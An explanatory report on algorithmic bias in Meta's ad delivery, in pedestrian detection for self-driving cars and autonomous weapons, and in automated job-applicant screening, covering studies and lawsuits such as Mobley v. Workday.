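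In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. The variance by sex was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of 18 comparisons, so there was less to correct. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the adverts that had VRS on. This weakens the result, because those adverts would naturally be close to their own average. Still, adverts as different as golf and hair care reached similar audiences with VRS on, which is good evidence that it works as intended.

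Delivery improved with VRS on, but adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six tests for the hair product, both of the groups being compared lost views. This is known as levelling down, which makes delivery more equal without giving anyone a better chance of seeing the advert.

The wording of the settlement allows this because it sets no minimum number of people an advert must reach. It also counts views instead of people. If the baseline were half men and half women, an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as equal. Finally, it gives every advert the same weight, however many views the advert receives. In a sample of 32,867 political adverts, which Imana and colleagues used as a stand-in for housing adverts, the largest 19% received 79% of all views. Meta could in theory leave those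 adverts uncorrected and still meet the 81% target for race. Imana and colleagues don't show that it has done so, but recommend that the reviewer check.

Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) seems to do much less for job adverts than for housing adverts. The hair product advert reached an audience that was 60–65% Black without VRS and 43–44% Black when labelled as housing. When it was labelled as employment or credit, the audience was 55–60% Black, and the variance was still above the 10% limit for housing. This was a single advert tested on three audiences, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But Meta has no legal obligation to meet the housing targets for job adverts, and employers are probably wrong to assume that both kinds of advert get the same treatment.

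The same study tested a simpler method, which split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than a single $20 campaign with VRS, and at a lower cost per person. The lost views therefore result from how Meta designed VRS and could be avoided while still delivering adverts equally. Meta would have to split the budget on behalf of housing advertisers, because the settlement stops it from offering them targeting by race or sex.

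### Rulings in Europe and a lawsuit in Washington

European regulators have looked mainly at job adverts. The campaign group Global Witness placed adverts for real vacancies on Facebook, using neutral images and wording. It ran tests in the Netherlands, France, Ireland, the United Kingdom, India and South Africa, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KVIA. Facebook showed adverts for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women. The tests did not control for qualifications, but they led to complaints in the Netherlands and France.

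On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by sex. The tests had created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta had to refute. The complainants' lawyers describe the reasoning in Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The institute held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and act against it, and that Meta had not shown that it did. According to Bannor, the tests also found differences by age, but the institute did not find age discrimination. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

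France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion about sex on 10 October 2025. It recommended that Meta correct the system within three months, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. Meta rejected the finding, Reuters reported that November in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*.

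In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a US civil rights organisation, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., over education adverts. It alleges that Meta's software shows for-profit college adverts disproportionately to Black users and public college adverts disproportionately to white users. For-profit colleges often leave their students, especially Black students, with high debts and lower salaries, according to the Equal Rights Center's *Behind the Scenes*. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, by a former employee of the group leading the lawsuit, cites an audit by Princeton researchers that found this racial pattern in who sees the adverts, even when the advertiser's own targeting was neutral.

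Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that it was immune under Section 230, a US law that shields internet platforms from liability for what other people publish on them. Ali and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that this immunity might not cover advert delivery, because the platform, not the advertiser, chooses who sees an advert. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court rejected all of Meta's arguments in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* and let the case proceed. She had to treat the centre's allegations as true when ruling on the motion, so the centre still has to prove them.

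Thomas Liu's case against Uber failed at this same stage because he lacked evidence that the company removed non-white drivers more often. He could not obtain Uber's ratings by race, but anyone with a small budget can buy Facebook adverts and measure who sees them.

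## Unequal detection of people by self-driving cars and autonomous weapons

A self-driving car has to detect a person before it can brake for them. Researchers have used publicly available detectors and street photographs to test whether the software misses some groups more often than others. Their most consistent finding is that detectors miss children far more often than adults. The evidence on skin tone is weaker and has changed over time.

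### From sensor to brake

Self-driving cars can sense people with cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras record colour and fine detail but depend on light. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, which rain weakens, while radar works better in bad weather but shows shapes too coarsely to identify people reliably, according to *CSNR and JMIM Based Spectral Band Selection for Reducing Metamerism* (2025).

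A detector, usually a neural network, searches each camera image and draws boxes around possible objects. It gives each box a class, such as "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, tracks the remaining objects from image to image, predicts where they will go and decides whether to brake.

An early mistake can affect every later step. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) cites the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car's software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and its prediction of her path also varied.

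No person could review each of these decisions in time. At 60 km/h, a car travels 16.7 metres a second. If its software responds within 0.3 seconds and its brakes slow it by 7 metres per second every second, it stops in about 25 metres. A reviewer who took two seconds to look at the image would add 33 metres to that distance. Ordinary cars increasingly brake by themselves too. In 2024 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, adopted a rule requiring light vehicles to have automatic emergency braking for pedestrians.

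A detector is biased if it consistently misses a larger share of people in one group than in others, not if it makes a single error. To calculate miss rates, researchers compare the detector's boxes with boxes drawn by hand. They divide the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover. If the detector's box is the right size but shifted sideways by a quarter of its width, the result is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. That person counts as found under the usual cut-off of 0.5, but as missed under a stricter one of 0.75.

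### The 2019 study of skin tone

In the best-known study of skin tone, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019), the gap in detection between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned pedestrians depended on the choice of cut-off. The study tested eight versions of two detectors on street photographs from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, with pedestrians labelled by skin tone. It measured average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses people or raises false alarms. Under the strict cut-off, the average score was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. Under the usual cut-off, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%.

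The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. This could cause errors in a car's estimate of a person's exact position, but it is not evidence that the car would fail to detect them.

The test set also included only 100 darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a score for a group that small could be off by 17 points, and that confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. They were somewhat reassured that the gap appeared in many models and in the larger set of training images, but testing more models on the same 100 people does little to rule out a sampling fluke.

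The gap remained when the researchers removed people who were partly hidden, and darkness did not explain it either. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as having found lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. But in the study's night images, the one detector tested did better on darker-skinned people. That result means little, because the images included only 15 of them.

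### Children, women and a result that changed

In *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues ran a larger test of eight detectors on 8,311 street images. They labelled the age group of 20,115 pedestrians and the sex of 16,070. For skin tone, they used 3,513 labels from the 2019 study.

The paper's result for skin tone changed between versions. An early version reported that detectors missed 38.6% of dark-skinned people and 31.1% of light-skinned people, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. Nearly all of the gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. Each missed 38.8% of dark-skinned people, but YOLOX missed only 8.1% of light-skinned people and RetinaNet only 10.8%. The other six detectors had an average gap of 0.2 points.

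Later versions, including the one published in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, report an overall gap of 0.44 percentage points, with light-skinned people slightly more likely to be missed. In dry weather, YOLOX now missed 3.5% of dark-skinned and 4.2% of light-skinned people. The number of people in each group had not changed, so the results presumably changed because of how the researchers ran or scored the two detectors. The early figure is no longer good evidence that detectors overlook dark-skinned people.

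The age gap held up. It was 19.7 points in the early version and 20.1 in the later ones. The sample included 19,524 adults but only 591 children, so Li and colleagues repeated the test with fewer adults. These are the results for five of the detectors with 80% of the adults:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.5 | 5.2 |
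| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.9 | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.7% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.3 |
| CSP | 37.5% | 50.4% | 12.9 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.4% | 61.3% | 16.9 | 1.4 |

On average, the eight detectors missed 44% of children and 24% of adults. The most accurate detectors missed the fewest children but had the highest ratios of child to adult miss rates.

Detectors missed women only about one percentage point more often than men overall, but in the paper's early version, the gap was 3.5 points at night and almost zero by day. In the later versions, the gap between children and adults rose from 22.5 points by day to 25.5 at night. Rain raised the miss rate from 18% to 29% for adults and from 39% to 51% for children, so the gap barely changed. But every detector's miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the rainy images contained only about 20 children.

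### Posture and disability

Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on 194,909 people photographed in 31 European cities. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed people standing with their legs together 6.8 percentage points more often than people whose legs were bent or apart. They missed people seen from the side 6.3 percentage points more often than people seen from behind. Both results matter for safety because people waiting at a kerb often stand with their legs together, and people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it.

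Hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate the most, by an average of 21.1 points, compared with 12.2 for a joint in the upper body and 4.7 for a part of the head. This may also make children harder to detect, since a parked car that covers an adult's legs can cover most of a small child.

Wheelchair users may face similar problems. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (2025), a review of road safety research, warns that detectors can miss them because of their low profile or confuse them with small vehicles. Testing for this is difficult because few collections of street images have labels for disabled people. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) found only one public collection with labels for children, elderly people and wheelchair users. Another collection, *PMMA* (2026), contains more than 28,000 images of people with wheelchairs, walkers and other mobility aids, all taken in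 a car park in Montréal. Detectors may do better there than on the road because a car park lacks the traffic and clutter of a street.

### When software sees a person but does not stop

Some researchers now use general-purpose language models to guide driving decisions, which could introduce bias even if the car detects everyone. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite an American study in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white ones for drivers to let them cross. To see whether models behave similarly, they had one model describe photographs of streets where someone was about to cross. They removed any mention of the pedestrian's sex, kept 3,157 of the descriptions and then varied only the details about the person.

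Qwen-3, a small model, stopped 92% of the time when the text did not mention the pedestrian's sex, but only 61% when it described the pedestrian as female. It stopped for only 10% of people described as paralysed. This may have been due to misreading the description to mean that the person could not move, rather than to prejudice, but the car would fail to stop either way. GPT-4o, a much larger model, stopped almost every time, and most differences between groups were not statistically significant.

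Yoldas and colleagues also tested models on photographs and compared decisions by how each model classified the pedestrian. Qwen-2.5-VL chose to stop for 7% of people it classified as fair-skinned and none it classified as dark-skinned. This is weaker evidence because the people appeared in different scenes. None of the tests involved a moving car, but they suggest removing personal details before the model decides, as a precaution. This takes deliberate effort, since the model that described the original 3,346 photographs mentioned the pedestrian's sex 258 times without being prompted to.

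### Possible causes

A shortage of training examples is one possible cause. The training images in the 2019 study included 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people. When Wilson and colleagues made each darker-skinned example count three times as much in training, the strict score rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people. The gap narrowed by only about one percentage point, so the weight given to each group seems to explain only part of it. The more common group is also not always detected more reliably. In the European images, detectors missed people with straight arms more often than people with bent arms, even though straight arms were three times as common.

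For children, size is a more convincing explanation. Li and colleagues found that both children and undetected pedestrians tended to take up less of the image. A person's height in an image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance from the camera, so a one-metre-tall child 20 metres away looks as tall as a 1.75-metre adult 35 metres away.

Suppose a detector notices people only once they reach a certain height in the image. A child has to be closer than an adult to reach that height, so a car that needs 25 metres to stop from 60 km/h could stop for the adult but hit the child at about 30 km/h.

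Poor light and low contrast may also contribute, because clothing and skin can blend into the background. The final version of the study by Li and colleagues found no consistent relationship between contrast and overall miss rates, though the gaps between groups tended to be smallest in the highest-contrast images. Such causes are hard to isolate in real photographs because the people, the weather and the street all vary together. Pathiraja and colleagues therefore used a driving simulator, in which they could change only the fog or a pedestrian's skin tone. They found that skin tone and body size could affect detection, depending on the mix of people in the scene.

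The choice of confidence threshold can also widen or narrow the gap in miss rates between groups. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested the YOLOv12-X detector at several thresholds. With no threshold, it missed 5.5% of people, and the gap between people with their legs together and everyone else was 4.6 percentage points. At a threshold of 0.75, it missed 51.3% of people, and the gap was 15.7 points. A lower threshold is safer for people whom the detector recognises with less confidence, but it also produces more false alarms, which can make a car brake suddenly and cause a crash.

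### From research detectors to cars on the road

A car could fail to notice a smaller share of children than the 44% missed in photographs, because it takes many images a second and needs to find a person in only some of them. If misses in different images were independent, a detector with these average miss rates would overlook 1.6% of children and 0.08% of adults in five images in a row. But a child who is small and half hidden in one image will usually be so in the next, so more images help less than this calculation suggests.

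Many self-driving cars combine cameras with lidar or radar, though some rely on cameras alone. Lidar provides its own light, so it should reduce problems caused by darkness. It may help less with detecting small children, since fewer laser pulses hit a small child than an adult at the same distance.

Tests on photographs can also give too much weight to people who are in no danger. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that missing someone in a distant crowd matters less than missing someone directly in front of the car, and that tests should concentrate on people nearby. The overall difference in detection rates between groups may not match the difference among people the car could hit.

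Crash records measure harm more directly, and can show whether a driverless fleet hits fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do. But they are much less useful for comparing groups. Suppose children make up 10% of the people who cross in front of a fleet's cars, and the cars have hit 20 pedestrians. If children and adults were equally likely to be hit, about two of the 20 would be children. If children were twice as likely to be hit, about four would be, but even with equal risk, there would be four or more about 13% of the time.

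A clear difference in crashes between children and adults would not prove that unequal detection was the cause, since children may also run into the road more often. Researchers would need to know how often people in each group cross in front of the cars and how soon the software detects them. A company could measure both from its cars' recordings, including those of the far more numerous encounters that end safely.

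### Weapons that select targets by sensor

A self-driving car endangers people mainly by failing to detect them. An autonomous weapon can also misclassify a civilian as a lawful target, which is a false positive. Suppose an area contains 20 combatants, 500 civilian men and 500 civilian women. A weapon's software flags 18 of the combatants as targets, but also 4% of the civilian men and 1% of the civilian women. It classifies 97% of the people correctly, but 25 of the 43 people it flags are civilians, and 20 of those civilians are men.

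A camera image doesn't show whether someone is a combatant, so the software must rely on proxies such as apparent age, sex, clothing or movement. The Global Observatory's *AI is Often Biased* (2021) gives the example of a group with partly covered faces, including women and children, whom a system might classify as men of military age. Recognising women and children more accurately would help them, but not the civilian men in the group. The software could correctly identify those men as being of military age and still wrongly treat them as combatants, which Danks and London would call interpretation bias.

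*The risks of autonomous weapons* examines how disabled people could also be at risk. If traffic software can confuse a wheelchair with a small vehicle, a weapon that targets vehicles might make the same mistake. Software trained in one country may also misinterpret clothing or behaviour in another. A higher confidence threshold would reduce wrongful attacks but might not remove the difference between groups.

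UN institutes have raised these concerns for years. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018) with input from Danks, explaining that different kinds of bias call for different standards and remedies. Its later research on gender, *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (Chandler, 2021), was expected to recommend audits during the design, testing and use of military AI. In a factsheet, UNIDIR (2024) calls for audits and more representative data, and asks countries to consider gender when they review whether new weapons are lawful.

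Nine governments, including Austria, Canada, Germany and Mexico, submitted a working paper on bias to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in March 2024, according to SIPRI (2024), a Swedish peace research institute. By September, the negotiators' draft text mentioned bias in data sets and automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when they have reason not to.

Colijn and Podar (2024), in *The issue of bias*, a paper for the youth advocacy group Encode Justice, object that the draft leaves out other kinds of bias. The objection is fair, since representative data and alert operators would not correct a badly chosen proxy. But they define bias as any flaw that makes an estimate differ from the true value, which would include flaws whose errors fall equally on every group. A rule against bias would be easier to test if it limited the false positive rate for civilians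 and how much that rate may differ between groups.

Much of the argument about weapons relies on evidence from civilian systems. Biometric Update reported in March 2024 that, according to the researcher Ingvild Bode, few people had covered bias in military AI at length. Bode thinks civilian findings still justify some assumptions about military AI, partly because civilian technology companies increasingly work with armed forces. Those findings make unequal errors in weapons plausible, but tests of pedestrian detectors measure only whether software detects a person, not whether it can distinguish a civilian from a combatant.

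Measuring that would require access to the weapon's software and images of civilians and combatants in realistic conditions, reliably labeled as one or the other. Researchers could compare pedestrian detectors because the software and the street photographs were public. Armed forces have strong reasons to keep their software and images secret, so an independent audit would probably need their cooperation.

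## Automated screening of job applicants

iTutorGroup, a company that taught English online to students in China, used software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, according to a lawsuit by the EEOC. The agency said that in 2020 the company turned away more than 200 qualified American applicants in this way. In August 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing.

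One applicant exposed the rule by applying twice. The company rejected her when she gave her real date of birth, but offered her an interview when she sent the same application with a later birth date.

Someone wrote this bias into the software on purpose. Danks and London would call it a problem of focus, since the rule used facts about applicants that it should have ignored. Most screening software is harder to test, but this bias was easy to prove because the form asked for a date of birth and the rule gave the same answer every time.

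### How screening software ranks and rejects

Employers commonly use fixed rules, known as knockout criteria, to reject anyone who lacks a licence or a work permit. Such a rule can be biased without mentioning a protected trait. For example, a rule against career gaps longer than six months would exclude many people who had been ill or had cared for a child.

Other software compares each résumé with the job posting. Candidate Skills Match, made by the software company Workday, extracts the skills named in each and grades the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

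A related method uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then ranks résumés by how closely their lists point in the same direction as the posting's:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The lists that represent real postings and résumés contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how a name can affect the score. If the posting's list is (1, 2) and a résumé's is (2, 2), their cosine similarity is 6 / (2.236 × 2.828) = 0.949. The résumé's list is computed from its whole text, including the applicant's name. If a different name changed that list to (2, 1.9), the similarity would fall to 0.940, and the applicant could rank below others with the same skills.

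Employers can also give a language model the job posting, the résumé and instructions, and ask it for a score or a yes-or-no answer. Changing the instructions can change the result, so two employers using the same model may screen applicants rather differently.

Software that ranks applicants can exclude people without formally rejecting them. If 500 people apply and a recruiter reads only the top 25 résumés, the other 475 applicants are excluded without human review. The software has in effect made those decisions, although its vendor could truthfully say that it rejected nobody.

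### Derek Mobley's hundred rejections

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, was qualified for them, and was rejected every time. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed his first complaint. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let much of the second proceed.

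Software could infer Mobley's race and age without his stating them, because his résumé listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. Some employers also required personality tests, which he alleges disadvantage people with depression. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, because knowing about a harmful effect is not the same as intending it. She allowed the claim of disparate impact, which concerns a seemingly neutral practice that disadvantages one group more than others. To support that claim, Mobley had to identify the practice, plausibly allege a disparity and link the two. Thomas Liu's case against Uber had failed to meet these requirements because he could cite only his own removal. Lin considered Mobley's case different because many employers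 in different industries had rejected him, and Workday was the common factor.

All these applications also shared Mobley's own résumé, so the rejections alone are weak evidence of bias. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), a radio station, reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that the plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who said that employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each of Mobley's applications independently had that chance of success, the probability of 100 failures would be 0.924¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 2,700. With a 2% chance, it would be 13%. Among millions of applicants, some qualified people will fail 100 times even if the software is unbiased. At this stage, however, Mobley's claim only had to be plausible.

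### When a software vendor counts as an employer

Workday argued that anti-discrimination law did not cover it because it only sold software. But the relevant federal laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Lin held that a vendor can be such an agent if employers delegate to it a task that is traditionally theirs, such as rejecting applicants, whether the vendor uses people or software to do it.

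At a hearing, the judge asked Workday to imagine a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers who buy it. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer could be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about this. The employers would therefore escape that charge because they didn't know, and the vendor because it was not an employer. Treating the vendor as the employers' agent allows it to be held liable. In Connecticut, a newer law has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

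Lin did not extend liability to every software company. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and discards those over 40, the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision. The same would apply to a vendor whose platform only carried out a rule the employer had written, as iTutorGroup's did. According to Mobley, Workday's tools were different because they used machine learning to recommend some applicants and reject others.

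There is also a practical argument for making vendors liable. An employer with 30 applicants over the age of 40 could not detect a modest age disparity, but a vendor could find it by pooling results from thousands of employers. However, Workday says its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' data.

The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Three more named plaintiffs later joined him and added claims under California law. In March 2026 Lin found that they had not connected those claims to California, but she let them try again.

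On 22 June 2026 she accepted the new version. The plaintiffs now alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters, so state law could apply even to applicants who lived and sought jobs elsewhere. She also held that Workday would be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable for theirs, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

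The same ruling let a disability claim proceed. According to HR Dive, the plaintiff has asthma and has survived cancer. She alleges that hiring software can infer illness from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Workday calls the claims false and said in a statement, "Our technology looks only at job qualifications" (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026). Even if that is true, the software could still disadvantage people who have been ill, since an unbroken work history may count as a qualification and also be a proxy for good health.

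### The age collective

On 16 May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, a type of lawsuit that people must sign up to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform on or after 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations".

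Workday replied that it made no recommendations, so nobody could belong to the group. It said its software did not screen people out or assess how likely they were to succeed, and employers could switch off the AI features or ignore them. Lin pointed to the grades from Candidate Skills Match and considered it possible that an applicant graded "low" had been denied a recommendation, even if the software could not reject anyone by itself.

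Lin's definition requires that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, that the result was something other than a recommendation to hire, and that either the employer received that result or Workday's software automatically rejected the applicant. She left it to the parties to work out which grades counted as a recommendation.

Members do not have to show that they would have got the job. The alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms, which can also happen to an unqualified applicant. However, only some members may be able to claim damages.

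In July 2025 Lin added applicants whom employers had assessed with software from HiredScore, a company that Workday had bought in 2024. The software includes Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters. That December the court approved a plan for notifying potential members, who had until 7 March 2026 to join, and more than 15,000 did. Workday had earlier told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period at issue, so the members are probably a tiny share of the people who might qualify.

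The age claim also faces a legal obstacle. Two federal appeals courts outside the Ninth Circuit have held that only employees, not job applicants, can sue over disparate impact under the age discrimination law, but Lin disagrees. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported that in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit immediately. The company could still raise it on appeal after a final judgment.

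### Did the software reject them?

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the collective. It also opposed the plaintiffs' separate request, filed in September, to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It says each employer's recruiters and managers decide whom to reject, and calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Late that month both requests were still undecided, with a hearing set for 9 March 2027.

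An applicant sees only a rejection email, or hears nothing. Several processes could lead to the same email, as these examples for someone over 40 illustrate:

| How the rejection came about | Did a person review the application? | Within the collective? |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's own knockout rule, run on Workday's platform | No | No |
| A low AI grade triggered an automatic rejection | No | Yes |
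| A recruiter rejected everyone graded "low" without opening their résumés | Not in substance | Yes |
| A recruiter saw the "low" grade, then read the résumé | Yes | Yes |
| A recruiter read the résumé with the AI features off | Yes | No |

Whether a decision was autonomous does not determine whether the applicant belongs in the lawsuit. An employer's knockout rule rejects applicants without human review, but Workday is not responsible for it under Lin's theory. Conversely, a recruiter may properly review an application after a biased grade has placed it near the bottom of the list.

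The plaintiffs infer automation mainly from the speed and timing of their rejections. A rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that no recruiter read the application that night, but it doesn't show what kind of software was used. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*, points out that an employer's simple knockout rule could have produced the rejection. A slow rejection doesn't show that a person reviewed the application either, because an employer can delay an automated email until office hours.

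Workday adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any argument that the rejections themselves are evidence of AI involvement, but it doesn't show that the features had no effect. If a feature cut an older applicant's chance of an interview from 8% to 4%, someone who sent 20 applications to each kind of employer would expect 1.6 interviews from those without it and 0.8 from those with it. Many people would get none from either. A proper test would compare older and younger applicants for the same jobs and check whether the gap in their interview rates was larger where the feature was on.

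The plaintiffs have struggled to get the data for such a test. Maatman and colleagues report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on 29 May 2026 that Workday did not have to hand over its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs did obtain contain no ages.

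Beeler also let Workday withhold the data from its own bias tests. The data were privileged because the company's lawyers had selected them to give legal advice. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously to make sure they do not harm protected groups. This may be true, but the plaintiffs can't check it, and a company that wants to keep unfavourable results secret now has a reason to run its tests through its lawyers. Some places, including New York City, have laws on auditing hiring tools.

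The dispute helps explain why lawsuits over hiring software are rare even though most large American employers use it. An applicant who wants to know whether software rejected her would need to find out which features the employer had turned on, what grade she received, and whether anyone opened her file before the rejection.

### Experiments with altered résumés

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by doing what the iTutorGroup applicant did, on a much larger scale. They change one detail of a résumé, usually the name, and see whether the software's assessment changes. None of the following experiments tested Workday's tools.

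In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested three embedding models for racial and gender bias. They added names associated with Black or white men or women to more than 500 real résumés, then used the models to compare these with more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of the statistical tests and female-associated names in 11.1%.

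These figures give the percentage of tests in which one group did significantly better. They do not mean that 85% of white applicants would beat an equally qualified Black applicant, because even a slight preference can be statistically significant in a large enough sample. The three models were all adapted from one language model, Mistral 7B, so their results are not independent.

Later experiments with other models found different patterns. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. Women got higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, while Black men got lower ones. The researchers estimated that, at a given cut-off, these differences could change otherwise similar applicants' chances of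 being hired by about one to three percentage points.

Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two matching résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so differences between the résumés could not explain the result. Every model chose the applicant with the woman's name more often overall. Most also tended to choose whichever applicant came first in the prompt, an equally arbitrary bias unrelated to sex or race.

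*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found little difference between groups in simple tests where models were told to avoid bias. When the tests included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white applicants and women over men. Models could also infer race from an applicant's college, as Mobley suspects Workday's software did, and their written reasoning showed no sign of it.

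Age may follow another pattern again, since post-training made the models that Bone and colleagues tested less likely to call back older applicants.

### Why the results differ

Results differ partly because the models do. They learn from different texts, which may contain different stereotypes, and their makers then train them further in different ways. This further training may reduce a bias against one group, overcorrect it or leave it unchanged. A result for a 2024 embedding model is therefore a poor guide to how a 2026 language model behaves, and testing either model doesn't show how a vendor's own system behaves.

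The measured bias also depends on how the question is asked. When Rozado asked the models to rate each résumé separately, women scored only negligibly higher on average. Forcing a model to choose between résumés can turn a negligible preference into a large one. For example, a model that rates a woman's résumé 7.51 out of 10 and an identical one from a man 7.50 could choose the woman every time if it had to pick one.

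A strict cut-off can have a similar effect. As with star ratings, a small gap matters most to people near the cut-off, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% puts many good applicants close to it. This may be one reason Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps under selective hiring, though the other details they gave about the company could affect a model in less obvious ways.

Names are an imperfect way to test for bias. A name can suggest class or age as well as race and sex, and Wilson and Caliskan found that how common a name was in written text also affected the results. Swapping names does not detect bias that arises from career gaps or graduation dates, which are the proxies at issue in the Workday case.

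An employer therefore can't rely on a general finding that language models favour women or white applicants. It would have to test its own model with its own instructions, job postings and cut-off, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model.

### Ten employers, one screener

When employers use copies of the same screening software, they wrongly reject the same people, which does the most harm to groups the software is biased against. Suppose an applicant is qualified for jobs at ten employers, each of which uses software to decide whom to interview. The software wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants in group A and 40% in group B. The employers may use ten independent screeners with these error rates, or ten copies of one screener that always makes the same decision about a given applicant.

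| | Ten independent screeners | Ten copies of one |
|---|---|---|
| Average interviews, group A | 8 | 8 |
| Average interviews, group B | 6 | 6 |
| Group A applicants rejected by all ten | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 |
| Group B applicants rejected by all ten | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 5 |

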